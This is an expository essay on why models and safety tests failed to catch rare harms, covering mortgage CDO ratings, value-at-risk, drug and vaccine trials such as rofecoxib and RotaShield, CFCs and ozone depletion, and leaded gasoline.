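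Fitch, the third large agency, put the chance of a AAA company bond defaulting within ten years at 0.19%. An agency that applied the same standard to this pool, with *p* at 5% and ρ at 0.3, would design the AAA tranche to lose money only if more than 47% of the loans defaulted. If *p* is actually 10%, the tranche's chance of losing money is 1.3%. If ρ is also 0.6, the chance is 5.5%, nearly thirty times the 0.19% standard.

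### Why the data could not show the error

Rating agencies estimated the default rates of mortgages from past defaults. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) point out in *A device for being able to book P&L* that subprime mortgage securities (backed by loans to people with poor credit) dated only from the 1990s. The record therefore covered a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one fairly mild recession. While prices rise, a borrower who cannot keep up the payments can usually sell the house and repay the loan, but when prices fall, the house may be worth less than the debt.

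A larger sample of loans would not have helped much. All the loans in a country share one *M*, so a million loans observed through one good period provide a million observations of *Z* but only one of *M*. If *M* happens to be +1, then 0.4% of the loans in the example default. An analyst could measure that rate very precisely, but it is less than a tenth of the true 5%. The *n* in the rule of three therefore has to count years, not loans. Ten years without a national fall in house prices are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of a fall as high as 26% a year. The limit should be even higher, because house prices tend to rise or fall for years at a time, so ten consecutive years amount to fewer than ten independent trials.

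There was even less evidence about ρ. When Standard & Poor's, the other large agency, introduced its CDO software in 2001, it relied largely on judgment to set the correlation between mortgage securities at 0.3, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry.

The choice mattered most in the second round of pooling. Imagine a CDO made of 100 tranches like the one in the example, each from a different mortgage pool and each with a 4.3% chance of losing money. If the correlation between the tranches is 0.3, the chance that more than 40% of them lose money is about 0.3%. But if every pool depends on the same national housing market, every tranche starts to lose money when *M* falls below −1.72, and the chance that all of them do is 4.3%. Combining the tranches then provides almost no diversification. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, like that of the separately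 written programs whose authors made mistakes in the same places.

Coval and colleagues simulated the same effect with 40 pools of 100 bonds. When each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years, a second-round middle tranche earned a AAA rating. Raising the chance to 7.5% lowered that tranche's rating to the BBB range. At 10%, it lost half its expected payments, while the top tranches of the original pools lost only 0.01% of theirs.

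### What happened to the AAA grades

Coval and colleagues report that in 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and similar loans. Of 30 such AAA tranches that the investment bank Merrill Lynch sold that year, 27 fell to "junk", the grades below BBB. Maxim Group managed eight mortgage CDOs. According to the FCIC, two defaulted on interest payments, including payments to AAA investors, and rating agencies downgraded every AAA bond in the other six to junk.

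Standard & Poor's had put the chance of a AAA CDO tranche defaulting within five years at 0.12%, but about 28% defaulted, according to the agency's own figures, which Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012).

Ordinary mortgage securities did much better than CDOs. A downgrade is a change in a rating agency's opinion, and many downgraded bonds kept paying. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig followed privately issued mortgage securities through 2013 and found that those rated AAA had lost 2.3% on average. That is far too much for a bond that was supposed to be nearly riskless, but far below the CDO figures. This difference is roughly what one would expect from the simulations, since first-round senior tranches were well protected against losses, while CDOs magnified every error in the estimates for the securities beneath them.

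### How the models changed the market

The agencies had estimated default rates from loans made before CDOs became important buyers, and their ratings helped change later loans. Standard & Poor's let anyone download its CDO software. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to search for the highest-yielding securities that would still produce a large enough AAA tranche. High yields usually mean investors see high risk, so these programs were in effect searching for risks the agencies had missed.

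CDO managers, who earned fees on the volume they bought, outbid the insurers and other specialists who had traditionally bought the lower mortgage tranches and examined the loans behind them. The FCIC argues that without this demand, lenders would have sold fewer mortgages and had less reason to push so hard to make them. Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, when it made up 22% of new mortgages. Borrowers put down smaller deposits and provided less proof of income. By then, an estimate of *p* based on 1990s data was out of date, even without considering possible changes in house prices.

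The agencies had a financial incentive not to examine the securities too closely, because the banks that issued them paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. The revenue of the three largest agencies doubled between 2002 and 2007, to over $6 billion, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee heard that most of the increase came from rating complex securities. *Credit Rating Crisis* reports that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later. That is what one would expect if issuers sometimes picked the most lenient agency, but it does not prove that they did.

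Many banks also kept the top tranches of the CDOs they sold, because their models showed almost no risk and the banks needed to hold little or no capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) against them. MacKenzie and Spears list losses on these CDOs of $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at the Swiss bank UBS. Firms that should have been able to absorb each other's losses all lost heavily at the same time. MacKenzie and Spears use the term "counterperformativity" for cases like this, in which using a model makes it less accurate. The agencies' assumption that defaults were modestly correlated helped cause a wave of highly correlated defaults.

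### The people who distrusted the copula

The best-known popular account is the journalist Felix Salmon's *Recipe for Disaster* (2009), an article for *Wired*, which said that Li's formula would go down in history for its part in the losses and that people had largely ignored warnings about its limitations. MacKenzie and Spears's interviews complicate that account. Of the eight quants they spoke to before the crisis, five volunteered an opinion of the copula. Four disliked it, including two who had made important contributions to it. One called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation". The fifth, the most junior, defended it as flexible and quick but conceded that it underestimated extreme events.

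Quants had evidence against the Gaussian copula model. It allows only one correlation for a given pool, but they always needed a higher figure to match the market price of the top tranche than to match the middle ones. In May 2005 Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. Several hedge funds and banks lost heavily on trades between tranches, and on some days no correlation could reproduce the market's prices. The quants waited for the trouble to pass and kept using the same model.

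MacKenzie and Spears attribute this to how traders were paid. A CDO trade lasted five to ten years, and most traders expected to change jobs before it ended, so they wanted the whole expected profit to count towards that year's bonus. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, auditors allowed this only if the bank could show a credible estimate of the trade's value and a proper hedge, meaning an offsetting position that protected the profit. In practice, the estimate had to come from the model everyone else used. A quant with a better model would have calculated different hedges, appeared to be taking wild risks, and perhaps lost money for years while the market went on pricing with the copula. J.P. Morgan's quants invented the version that became standard, but the bank did not use it for its own valuations until a year later, and did so then because everyone else had.

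This evidence is limited because most of these sceptics worked with CDOs of company debt in the derivatives departments of investment banks, where losses were large but survivable. The ruinous losses came from mortgage CDOs, which other departments often handled and which the agencies rated with simpler versions of the model. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm managing mortgage CDOs which correlation model it used, he got a blank stare, because the firm had no model of its own. Goldman Sachs was a partial exception, since it estimated the risks of mortgage CDOs from market prices instead of old default records. MacKenzie and Spears suspect this helped the bank get out of subprime mortgages in late 2006, but lawsuits kept them from interviewing the people involved.

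### Value-at-risk and the 25-sigma days

Banks used another set of models to limit their own traders' losses. The standard measure, value-at-risk, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small fraction of days, usually 1%. One common way to calculate it is to work out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days and rank the results. The fifth-worst loss is roughly the 99% value-at-risk, no matter how large the four worse losses were.

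The figure also depends on which days are in the window. International rules from 1996 required only one year of data. Markets change, and recent days are often the best guide to tomorrow, which was a reason to use a short window. But a window full of calm days produces a low figure. If a portfolio's gains and losses follow a bell curve and their standard deviation quadruples, losses will exceed the old 99% limit on 28% of days.

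In August 2007, funds that traded shares by computer suddenly lost money at the same time. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the use of mathematics in finance, describes one common strategy that lost about 25% in three days. Based on the strategy's volatility in 2006, this was a loss of seven standard deviations, which would be expected once in 6.4 billion years if returns followed a bell curve.

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs announced that one of its large funds had lost 27% of its value since January. David Viniar, its chief financial officer, said the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves" on several consecutive days. Commentators took this to mean a once-in-100,000-years event. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare such losses would be if daily returns followed a normal distribution. A loss of at least three standard deviations would occur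 about once in three years, and one of at least five about once in nearly 14,000 years. The expected wait for an eight-standard-deviation loss is longer than the age of the universe, and for 25 it is about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. Several such days in a row were therefore strong evidence that Goldman's model was wrong.

Dowd and colleagues anticipated the defence that real losses have fatter tails than the bell curve. They called it true but irrelevant, since even a vastly higher probability would still be tiny. That goes too far. Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a fat-tailed curve that statisticians sometimes fit to share prices, gives a 25-standard-deviation loss about once in 300 years. The remark about 25-standard-deviation losses discredits the bell curve, and the standard deviation as a measure of how bad things can get, but it does not show that the losses were nearly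 impossible.

The same point follows from Bayes' theorem. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) applies the theorem to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose collapse in 1998 gave bankers evidence against the bell curve nine years before Viniar spoke. The fund's partners included two Nobel laureates in economics, and at least two partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event. Suppose an observer was 99.99% sure before the loss that the bell curve was right, and thought such a loss had a one-in-a-million chance if it was wrong. After the loss, the observer should put the chance that the bell curve is right at about one in 13 trillion.

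### What the rules changed

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where regulators from the main financial centres agree common standards, began correcting its rules in 2009. It required banks to add a "stressed" value-at-risk, calculated from a year of heavy losses, to the ordinary figure. For banks using its standard method, it also doubled the capital required against a AAA security backed by other securitised debt.

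In 2016 the committee went further and agreed to replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. If losses follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the change matters when extreme losses are more common than under a bell curve. Banks must use data from a period of severe stress, chosen from records going back at least to 2007, and may not use their own models for the securitised debt they trade. Governments have been slow to apply these rules, and the European Union has postponed them more than once. Using data from past stress also protects a bank only against troubles similar to those in the data.

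In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules. It also required firms that securitise loans to keep at least 5% of the risk, though regulators later exempted standard mortgages, which make up much of the market. Issuers still pay for most ratings. The Federal Reserve now tests every year whether large banks could survive a hypothetical recession, which need not have a precedent in the banks' records. The 2025 scenario included a one-third fall in house prices.

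The committee also introduced a leverage ratio, which requires a bank's capital to equal at least 3% of its total exposures, regardless of their estimated risk.

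## Rofecoxib, RotaShield and drug harms that trials missed

Rating agencies graded mortgage securities from old records, but drug companies face a stricter test. They must try a medicine on people before selling it, usually in a randomized trial against a placebo or an older drug. Dangerous side effects still get past these trials, sometimes because the trials could not have detected them and sometimes because people explained away the evidence.

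### What a trial can detect

Testing normally has three phases before approval. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what doses the body tolerates. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or a standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and regulators rely mainly on this phase when deciding whether to license the drug. Studies after approval are sometimes called phase 4.

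If 3,000 people take a new drug in its trials and none of them has a particular serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, the drug could harm 1,000 people if a million take it. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that the trials will produce no cases.

A trial with enough patients may still be too short. Many phase 3 trials last weeks or months, while patients with chronic illnesses may take the drug for decades. Researchers also often exclude pregnant women, very old people and patients with several illnesses, partly to protect them and partly because their results are hard to interpret, but doctors may later prescribe the drug to all of them.

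The harm may also look like a common illness. Suppose 1% of a drug's users would have a heart attack in any year without it, and the drug doubles that rate. A three-month trial with 2,000 people on the drug and 2,000 on placebo would produce, on average, ten heart attacks in the drug group and five in the placebo group. Such a trial would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. Doctors would not suspect the drug either, since some of their patients have heart attacks anyway. Yet if a million people took the drug for a year, it would cause 10,000 heart attacks.

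Thalidomide harmed a group that nobody had tested. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957. It seemed so safe that researchers could not find a dose that killed a mouse. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and by the time Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961, it had caused missing limbs and other defects in around 10,000 babies. No trial in adults who were not pregnant could have found these defects, however large the trial. Tests on pregnant rats might have missed them too, because rats are much less sensitive to the drug than rabbits.

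Because such defects were normally very rare, two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, independently noticed the pattern. Regulators then demanded much more testing. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of early trials. This protected unborn children from experimental drugs but left doctors knowing less about how new medicines affected women. The FDA reversed the advice in 1993.

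### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. In the 1990s it put about 50,000 American children in hospital and killed about 20 each year. Worldwide, it killed about 600,000 children a year. These figures come from *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a 1999 report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The first rotavirus vaccine licensed in the United States was RotaShield, which the drug company Wyeth began selling in 1998.

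In RotaShield's trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 infants in the comparison groups developed intussusception, in which one stretch of bowel slides inside the next and blocks it. The rate was 2.3 times as high in the vaccinated group, but if the vaccine had no effect on intussusception, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time. The timing was more suspicious, because three of the five vaccinated infants fell ill six or seven days after a dose.

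Despite the lack of statistical significance, officials listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible side effect and recommended watching for it. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a review of the evidence, they also created a search term for it in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of suspected reactions from doctors, parents and manufacturers.

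By 7 July 1999 VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. Thirteen of the infants had fallen ill after the first of the three doses, and twelve within a week of a dose. Eight needed surgery, and all recovered. The number of cases alone was not alarming. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June, and 14 to 16 infants would be expected to develop intussusception by chance within a week of a dose. VAERS had only 11 such cases among infants vaccinated by then.

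The CDC was concerned anyway because doctors and parents do not report every case. A later study estimated that VAERS had received 47% of them, which would mean the 11 reports represented about 23 cases. The CDC also had preliminary results from searches of hospital records for cases in two places. At Kaiser Permanente, a health plan in northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, but this was based on one baby, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 50. Minnesota had a similar rate, based on three babies.

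None of this evidence was conclusive, but it was consistent. The CDC recommended postponing the vaccine while it waited for more data. Rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a delay would do little harm. In October the CDC's advisory committee withdrew the recommendation to vaccinate, and Wyeth took RotaShield off the market.

Two years later, a workshop reviewed six studies of the risk. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) reports that the experts concluded the vaccine caused intussusception in about 1 in 10,000 recipients. The estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000, while the CDC's first estimate had been 1 in 2,500 to 5,000. At 1 in 10,000, the vaccine would have caused about one case among the 10,054 infants in the original trials, so the five cases that made officials wary were probably partly coincidence.

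Some researchers doubted that the vaccine had caused any lasting increase. Studies of hospital admissions across whole states found little or no rise, and government scientists suggested that RotaShield had only brought forward cases that would have happened later. The workshop found this intriguing but unproven. But the statewide studies had little chance of detecting the harm. Only 12.8% of infants had received the vaccine, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 would have raised total cases by about 3%, which year-to-year variation could easily hide.

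Even when the size of the risk was known, people still had to decide whether to accept it. If every American infant had received RotaShield, it would have caused roughly 400 cases of intussusception a year. About 0.3% of cases are fatal in rich countries, so there might have been one death a year, compared with 20 deaths and 50,000 hospital stays from rotavirus. In poor countries intussusception is far more often fatal, but so is rotavirus, and the case for the vaccine was probably stronger there. Peter and Myers note that people's willingness to accept a rare harm depends on how much disease they see around them. According to the review *Rotavirus Vaccines*, new vaccines were licensed only after eight more years of research.

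### Trials sized to find one side effect

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when Wyeth withdrew RotaShield. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) explains how Merck designed a trial to test for intussusception. Among 60,000 infants, half of them on placebo, the designers expected only about eight cases in the weeks after a dose if the vaccine was harmless. They therefore set 60,000 as the minimum and planned to add infants in groups of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000, if the results were not clear enough.

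An independent board monitored the cases as they came in and could recommend stopping the trial as soon as the vaccinated group had a statistically significant excess. The designers simulated the trial 10,000 times for each level of risk. A harmless vaccine passed in 94% of the simulations. The trial flagged a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk in 85% or 91% of them, depending on which CDC estimate the designers used. Staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants.

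The trial eventually enrolled about 70,000 infants. Six in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group developed intussusception within 42 days of a dose. A trial of a competing vaccine, Rotarix, in more than 60,000 infants also found no sign of the problem, and both vaccines came into wide use.

After licensing, researchers still found a small risk of intussusception. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*, a study of a newer Indian vaccine, cites estimates of about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants in countries including the United States, Australia and Mexico, though studies in sub-Saharan Africa found no extra cases. At those rates, the roughly 35,000 infants who received RotaTeq in the trial would have had at most about two extra cases, too few to distinguish from chance. The highest of these estimates is not far below the lowest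 for RotaShield, which was about eight per 100,000. Health authorities kept the new vaccines in use because they judged that the benefits outweighed the risk.

### Rofecoxib

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Merck designed rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to block only COX-2, and the FDA approved it in May 1999. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials without any apparent increase in heart attacks, but few had taken it for long.

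Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR to show that the drug was easier on the stomach. It compared a high dose of rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. According to Primary Care Notebook's *VIGOR study*, patients on rofecoxib had 2.1 serious stomach and bowel events per 100 patients per year, compared with 4.5 on naproxen. But their rate of serious blood clots, including heart attacks, was 1.67, compared with 0.70 on naproxen. Twenty patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

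VIGOR had no placebo group, because patients with rheumatoid arthritis cannot reasonably go untreated for months. The trial therefore could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, an ambiguity the consumer guide Worst Pills, Best Pills pointed out to patients. Merck favoured the second explanation, which had some support. Naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does, and a 2001 analysis that pooled Merck's trials found more cardiovascular problems with rofecoxib than with naproxen, but no more than with placebo.

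To account for the whole difference, though, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, whereas aspirin prevents perhaps a third. There was also a plausible way for rofecoxib to do harm. In 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had reported that blocking COX-2 lowers the body's production of prostacyclin, a substance that discourages clotting, without reducing a substance that promotes it.

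*Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), published in December 2005 by the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that the data in the VIGOR article were inaccurate and left out three heart attacks in the rofecoxib group. All three patients had been at low risk, which weakened the article's claim that the excess heart attacks occurred only in people who should have been taking aspirin. The VIGOR authors replied that the three heart attacks had happened after the planned cut-off date for counting them. They had, but the cut-off for stomach events, on which rofecoxib did better, was a month later.

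Peter Jüni and colleagues at the University of Berne later combined the trials in the order their results came in, to see what could have been learned at the time. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk on rofecoxib was 2.3 times as high as on the comparison treatments (95% interval 1.2 to 4.3). They found little evidence that the result depended on whether the comparison was naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo. VIGOR supplied nearly half the heart attacks, so the combined result was not fully independent of that trial. It was still enough to justify a large placebo-controlled trial with heart attacks as its main outcome. Merck did not run one, and the FDA settled for adding VIGOR's results to the drug's label in 2002.

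The answer came from APPROVe, a trial testing whether rofecoxib prevented colon polyps. It compared the drug with a placebo in 2,600 people, so naproxen could not explain any difference. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reports that 3.5% of the patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% on placebo, even though the trial excluded people with cardiovascular disease. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who had been warning about the drug since 2001, wrote that the discovery had come "only by happenstance". Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004.

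Merck said the risk appeared only after 18 months of use, which would have helped explain why shorter trials missed it. In 2006 the journal corrected the analysis, and the evidence for a delay was no longer statistically significant.

The best-known estimate of the total harm came from David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues. In 2005 they calculated that rofecoxib had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They assumed that ordinary doses doubled the risk and high doses raised it fivefold, as Merck's trials suggested. The range reflects different estimates of how common heart attacks would have been among such patients without the drug, but not uncertainty about the doubling. APPROVe's results for blood clots were consistent with anything from 1.2 to 3.1 times the normal risk, and at 1.2, ordinary doses would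 have caused only about a fifth as many cases as a doubling would. Graham's study of Kaiser Permanente patients also found a smaller effect at ordinary doses, about 1.5 times the risk on celecoxib, a similar drug. The total was probably in the tens of thousands, but nobody can give a reliable figure.

Before 2000, trials of that size and length could easily miss the harm. After VIGOR, the remaining obstacle to recognizing it was an untested assumption about naproxen, and rofecoxib stayed on sale for another four years.

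### Monitoring after approval

Voluntary reports worked well for RotaShield because intussusception is rare in babies and followed the vaccine within days. They would have helped little with rofecoxib, since few doctors would report a heart attack in a sixty-year-old as a drug reaction. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require safety studies after approval and told it to build a system for searching medical and insurance records. With such a system, researchers can compare rates of illness between people who take a drug and people who do not.

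Voluntary reports worked again in the recent case of Ixchiq, a chikungunya vaccine. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain, which can last for months. The French company Valneva makes Ixchiq from a live, weakened form of the virus, and the FDA approved it in November 2023. The main trial had more than 4,000 participants, according to Big Molecule Watch's *UK’s MHRA Grants Marketing Authorization for Chikungunya Vaccine* (2025). Pharmacy Times' *Ixchiq Vaccine Linked to Fatal Adverse Events in Seniors* reports that in the company's studies, 1.6% of recipients had chikungunya-like symptoms that limited their daily activities, and two went to hospital. The vaccine's label warned of such reactions. But only about a tenth of the main trial's participants were 65 or older, so its results were much weaker evidence about them than about younger adults.

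By 7 May 2025 regulators knew of 17 serious reactions in people aged 62 to 89 who had received the vaccine, two of them fatal. American and European authorities paused its use in older people that month. The European Medicines Agency's *Ixchiq* (2025) reports a total of 28 serious cases, including three deaths. About 36,000 doses had been used when the review began, which suggests about one serious reaction per 1,300 doses. That figure is rough because some cases go unreported and others may have had a different cause. The cause was much clearer in one death from encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, because tests found the vaccine strain of the virus in the patient's spinal fluid (FDA, 2025).

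Regulators with much the same evidence reached different decisions. The EMA lifted its restriction on people over 65 because they are also at greatest risk from chikungunya, and advised giving the vaccine only where there was a significant chance of infection. The FDA lifted its pause on 6 August, then suspended the licence on 22 August, partly because no study had yet confirmed that the vaccine prevented disease. The British regulator, the MHRA, first barred it for people aged 60 or over and for anyone with conditions such as diabetes or high blood pressure, according to its *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine*. In October 2026 the MHRA concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits for everyone and withdrew the authorisation.

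Other evidence suggested that younger people were also at risk. *Vaccin IXCHIQ*, an article in the French drug reference VIDAL, reports that the EMA further restricted the vaccine in 2026, to people at high risk of infection, after considering serious reactions in healthy young adults as well, including a case of meningitis.

Valneva (2026) disagrees with the British decision and says the decision followed a review of old data, with no new sign of danger. Doctors have now given about 187,000 doses worldwide, and the vaccine is still licensed in the European Union, Canada and Brazil. The company's main evidence of safety is a programme in Brazil that has vaccinated more than 61,000 people with no new safety concerns. All were between 18 and 59, so the programme provides no information about the age group in which most of the serious reactions occurred.

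## Chlorofluorocarbons and leaded gasoline

Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, led the development of both leaded gasoline and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that once cooled most refrigerators. Both products did their worst harm in places that the safety tests did not cover, whereas a drug trial at least examines the people who take the drug. Lead from car exhaust damaged the brains of children who had no symptoms, and CFCs destroyed ozone many miles above the ground.

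### A gas that was safe to breathe

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which are toxic and corrosive, or ethylene, which burns. Midgley and a colleague, Albert Henne, looked for a replacement and tested each candidate's boiling point, flammability and toxicity, according to Invention & Technology. They chose dichlorodifluoromethane (CCl₂F₂), later sold as Freon. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it.

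The early toxicity tests simulated a leak. Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested products for safety, put groups of 12 guinea pigs in chambers with different concentrations of gas. The testers removed three animals from each group after five minutes, half an hour, one hour and two hours, and watched them or examined their organs. A householder, repairman or firefighter might face similar exposures. At the US Bureau of Mines, Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930), in *RI 3013 Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*, considered the danger to the public from breathing a new kind of vapour in homes and public buildings. Production began that December.

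The tests correctly showed that CFCs are safe to breathe at ordinary concentrations. They are safe because they are so stable that they hardly react with anything, including living tissue. For the same reason, nothing near the ground breaks them down.

In 1971 the scientist James Lovelock, using a sensitive detector he had invented, found CCl₃F, another CFC, in every air sample from a voyage between England and Antarctica. The atmosphere held roughly as much of it as industry had ever made. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls that this made him wonder what would eventually happen to the gas. Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, took up the problem in 1973 with Mario Molina, who had just joined his group. Neither had worked on the atmosphere before.

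They first considered the usual ways the lower atmosphere removes gases. Visible sunlight splits coloured gases, but CFCs are colourless. Rain washes out gases that dissolve in water, and CFCs barely dissolve. Most other carbon compounds react with hydroxyl, a fragment of water that attacks their hydrogen atoms, but these CFCs contain no hydrogen. The molecules therefore drift for decades until some rise to about 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone that blocks the sun's harshest ultraviolet light. There, that ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms.

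### The chlorine cycle

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. In 1974 Molina and Rowland showed that a free chlorine atom would destroy it in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide. In the second, the chlorine monoxide gives up that oxygen to a free oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone. Together, the steps turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can react again.

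Chlorine sometimes takes a hydrogen atom from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone. But a chlorine atom is about a thousand times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, and hydroxyl can release the chlorine from hydrogen chloride. Rowland estimated that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules on average. At that rate, a kilogram of chlorine could destroy about 135 tonnes of ozone, although sunlight keeps making more ozone. Industry was releasing about a million tonnes of CFCs a year.

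Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already worked out the same cycle in 1973 while studying chlorine from volcanoes and from the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. Molina and Rowland identified a much larger source of chlorine. They calculated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years, and warned that any damage would keep growing for some time after emissions stopped. In 1975 two research groups sent up balloons to collect air from the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone. They found that CFC concentrations fell with height just as Molina and Rowland had predicted.

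### The Antarctic measurements

Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units. The global average is about 300 units, which would form a layer three millimetres thick if all the ozone were brought down to the ground. By the early 1980s, models predicted that CFCs would reduce total ozone by only about 1% per decade.

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s with an instrument that compares two wavelengths of ultraviolet light, one of which ozone absorbs. In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that the October average, which was between 300 and 320 Dobson units in the 1960s, had fallen below 200 in 1984. They suspected that CFCs were the cause.

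NASA had been measuring ozone from a satellite since 1978. Its software flagged readings below 180 units as unreliable but kept them, and the team noticed the flags. In the popular version of the story, the software discarded the low readings as errors, and NASA found the hole only when it went back to the data after the British paper. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) admits in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* that he had often told the story this way until he looked for the evidence.

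*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) is an account by two members of that team. The satellite measured reflected light, and the software converted it to ozone values by comparing it with 21 standard profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 units. The software could not reliably process anything far outside that range. Processing was months behind, so the team first saw the October 1983 data in June 1984. They ruled out a satellite fault and checked the readings against the ground station at the South Pole, which they trusted. The station's measurements showed normal ozone, about twice the satellite's figure, but they were wrong. Schmidt explains that somebody had read the wrong channels on the instrument.

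New data from the South Pole in October 1984 matched the satellite measurements. In December, five months before the British paper was published, the satellite team submitted a summary to a conference to be held in Prague the following August. Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own work, but the surviving conference summary and the South Pole group's public withdrawal of its 1983 figures in 1986 support their account.

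The popular story is still partly right, because the software wasn't built to recognise ozone that low and marked these important readings as doubtful. In an interview quoted below Schmidt's article, Farman complained that NASA had been flagging about 70% of the October data without telling anyone. Other chances to find the hole earlier were missed for reasons unrelated to software. Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low values, but his letter never reached the satellite team. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, reported low ozone at a conference in 1984, and hardly anyone noticed.

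The models were wrong because they included only reactions between gases. Molina and Rowland had cautioned in 1974 that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacts on particles. In the Antarctic winter, thin clouds form in the cold stratosphere, and reactions on their surfaces turn hydrogen chloride and other harmless chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine rapidly destroys ozone in a related cycle that does not need free oxygen atoms. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986, and research flights over Antarctica confirmed chlorine's role the following year.

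### Lead in gasoline

Midgley's earlier success was tetraethyl lead, a liquid that stops engines from knocking. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), a history based on government archives, describes a warning from October 1922, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect in busy streets. One official there opposed an investigation, arguing that it might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. When the Surgeon General asked about safety, Midgley answered that nobody had collected experimental data, but that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect.

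General Motors then paid the Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, later obtained the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication. R. R. Sayers, who supervised this research, was also the first author of the 1930 report on Freon.

In late October 1924, five men died at a Standard Oil laboratory in Elizabeth, New Jersey, where workers were making tetraethyl lead. Another 35 of the 49 workers suffered tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. The Conversation reports six deaths there and 11 at other plants. New York City and several states banned leaded gasoline. The day after the last man died, the Bureau of Mines announced that its experiments had found no danger to the public.

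The deaths drew attention to the concentrated liquid, which can kill within days, and the companies blamed careless workers. The danger to drivers, pedestrians and children came instead from breathing and swallowing small amounts of lead for years.

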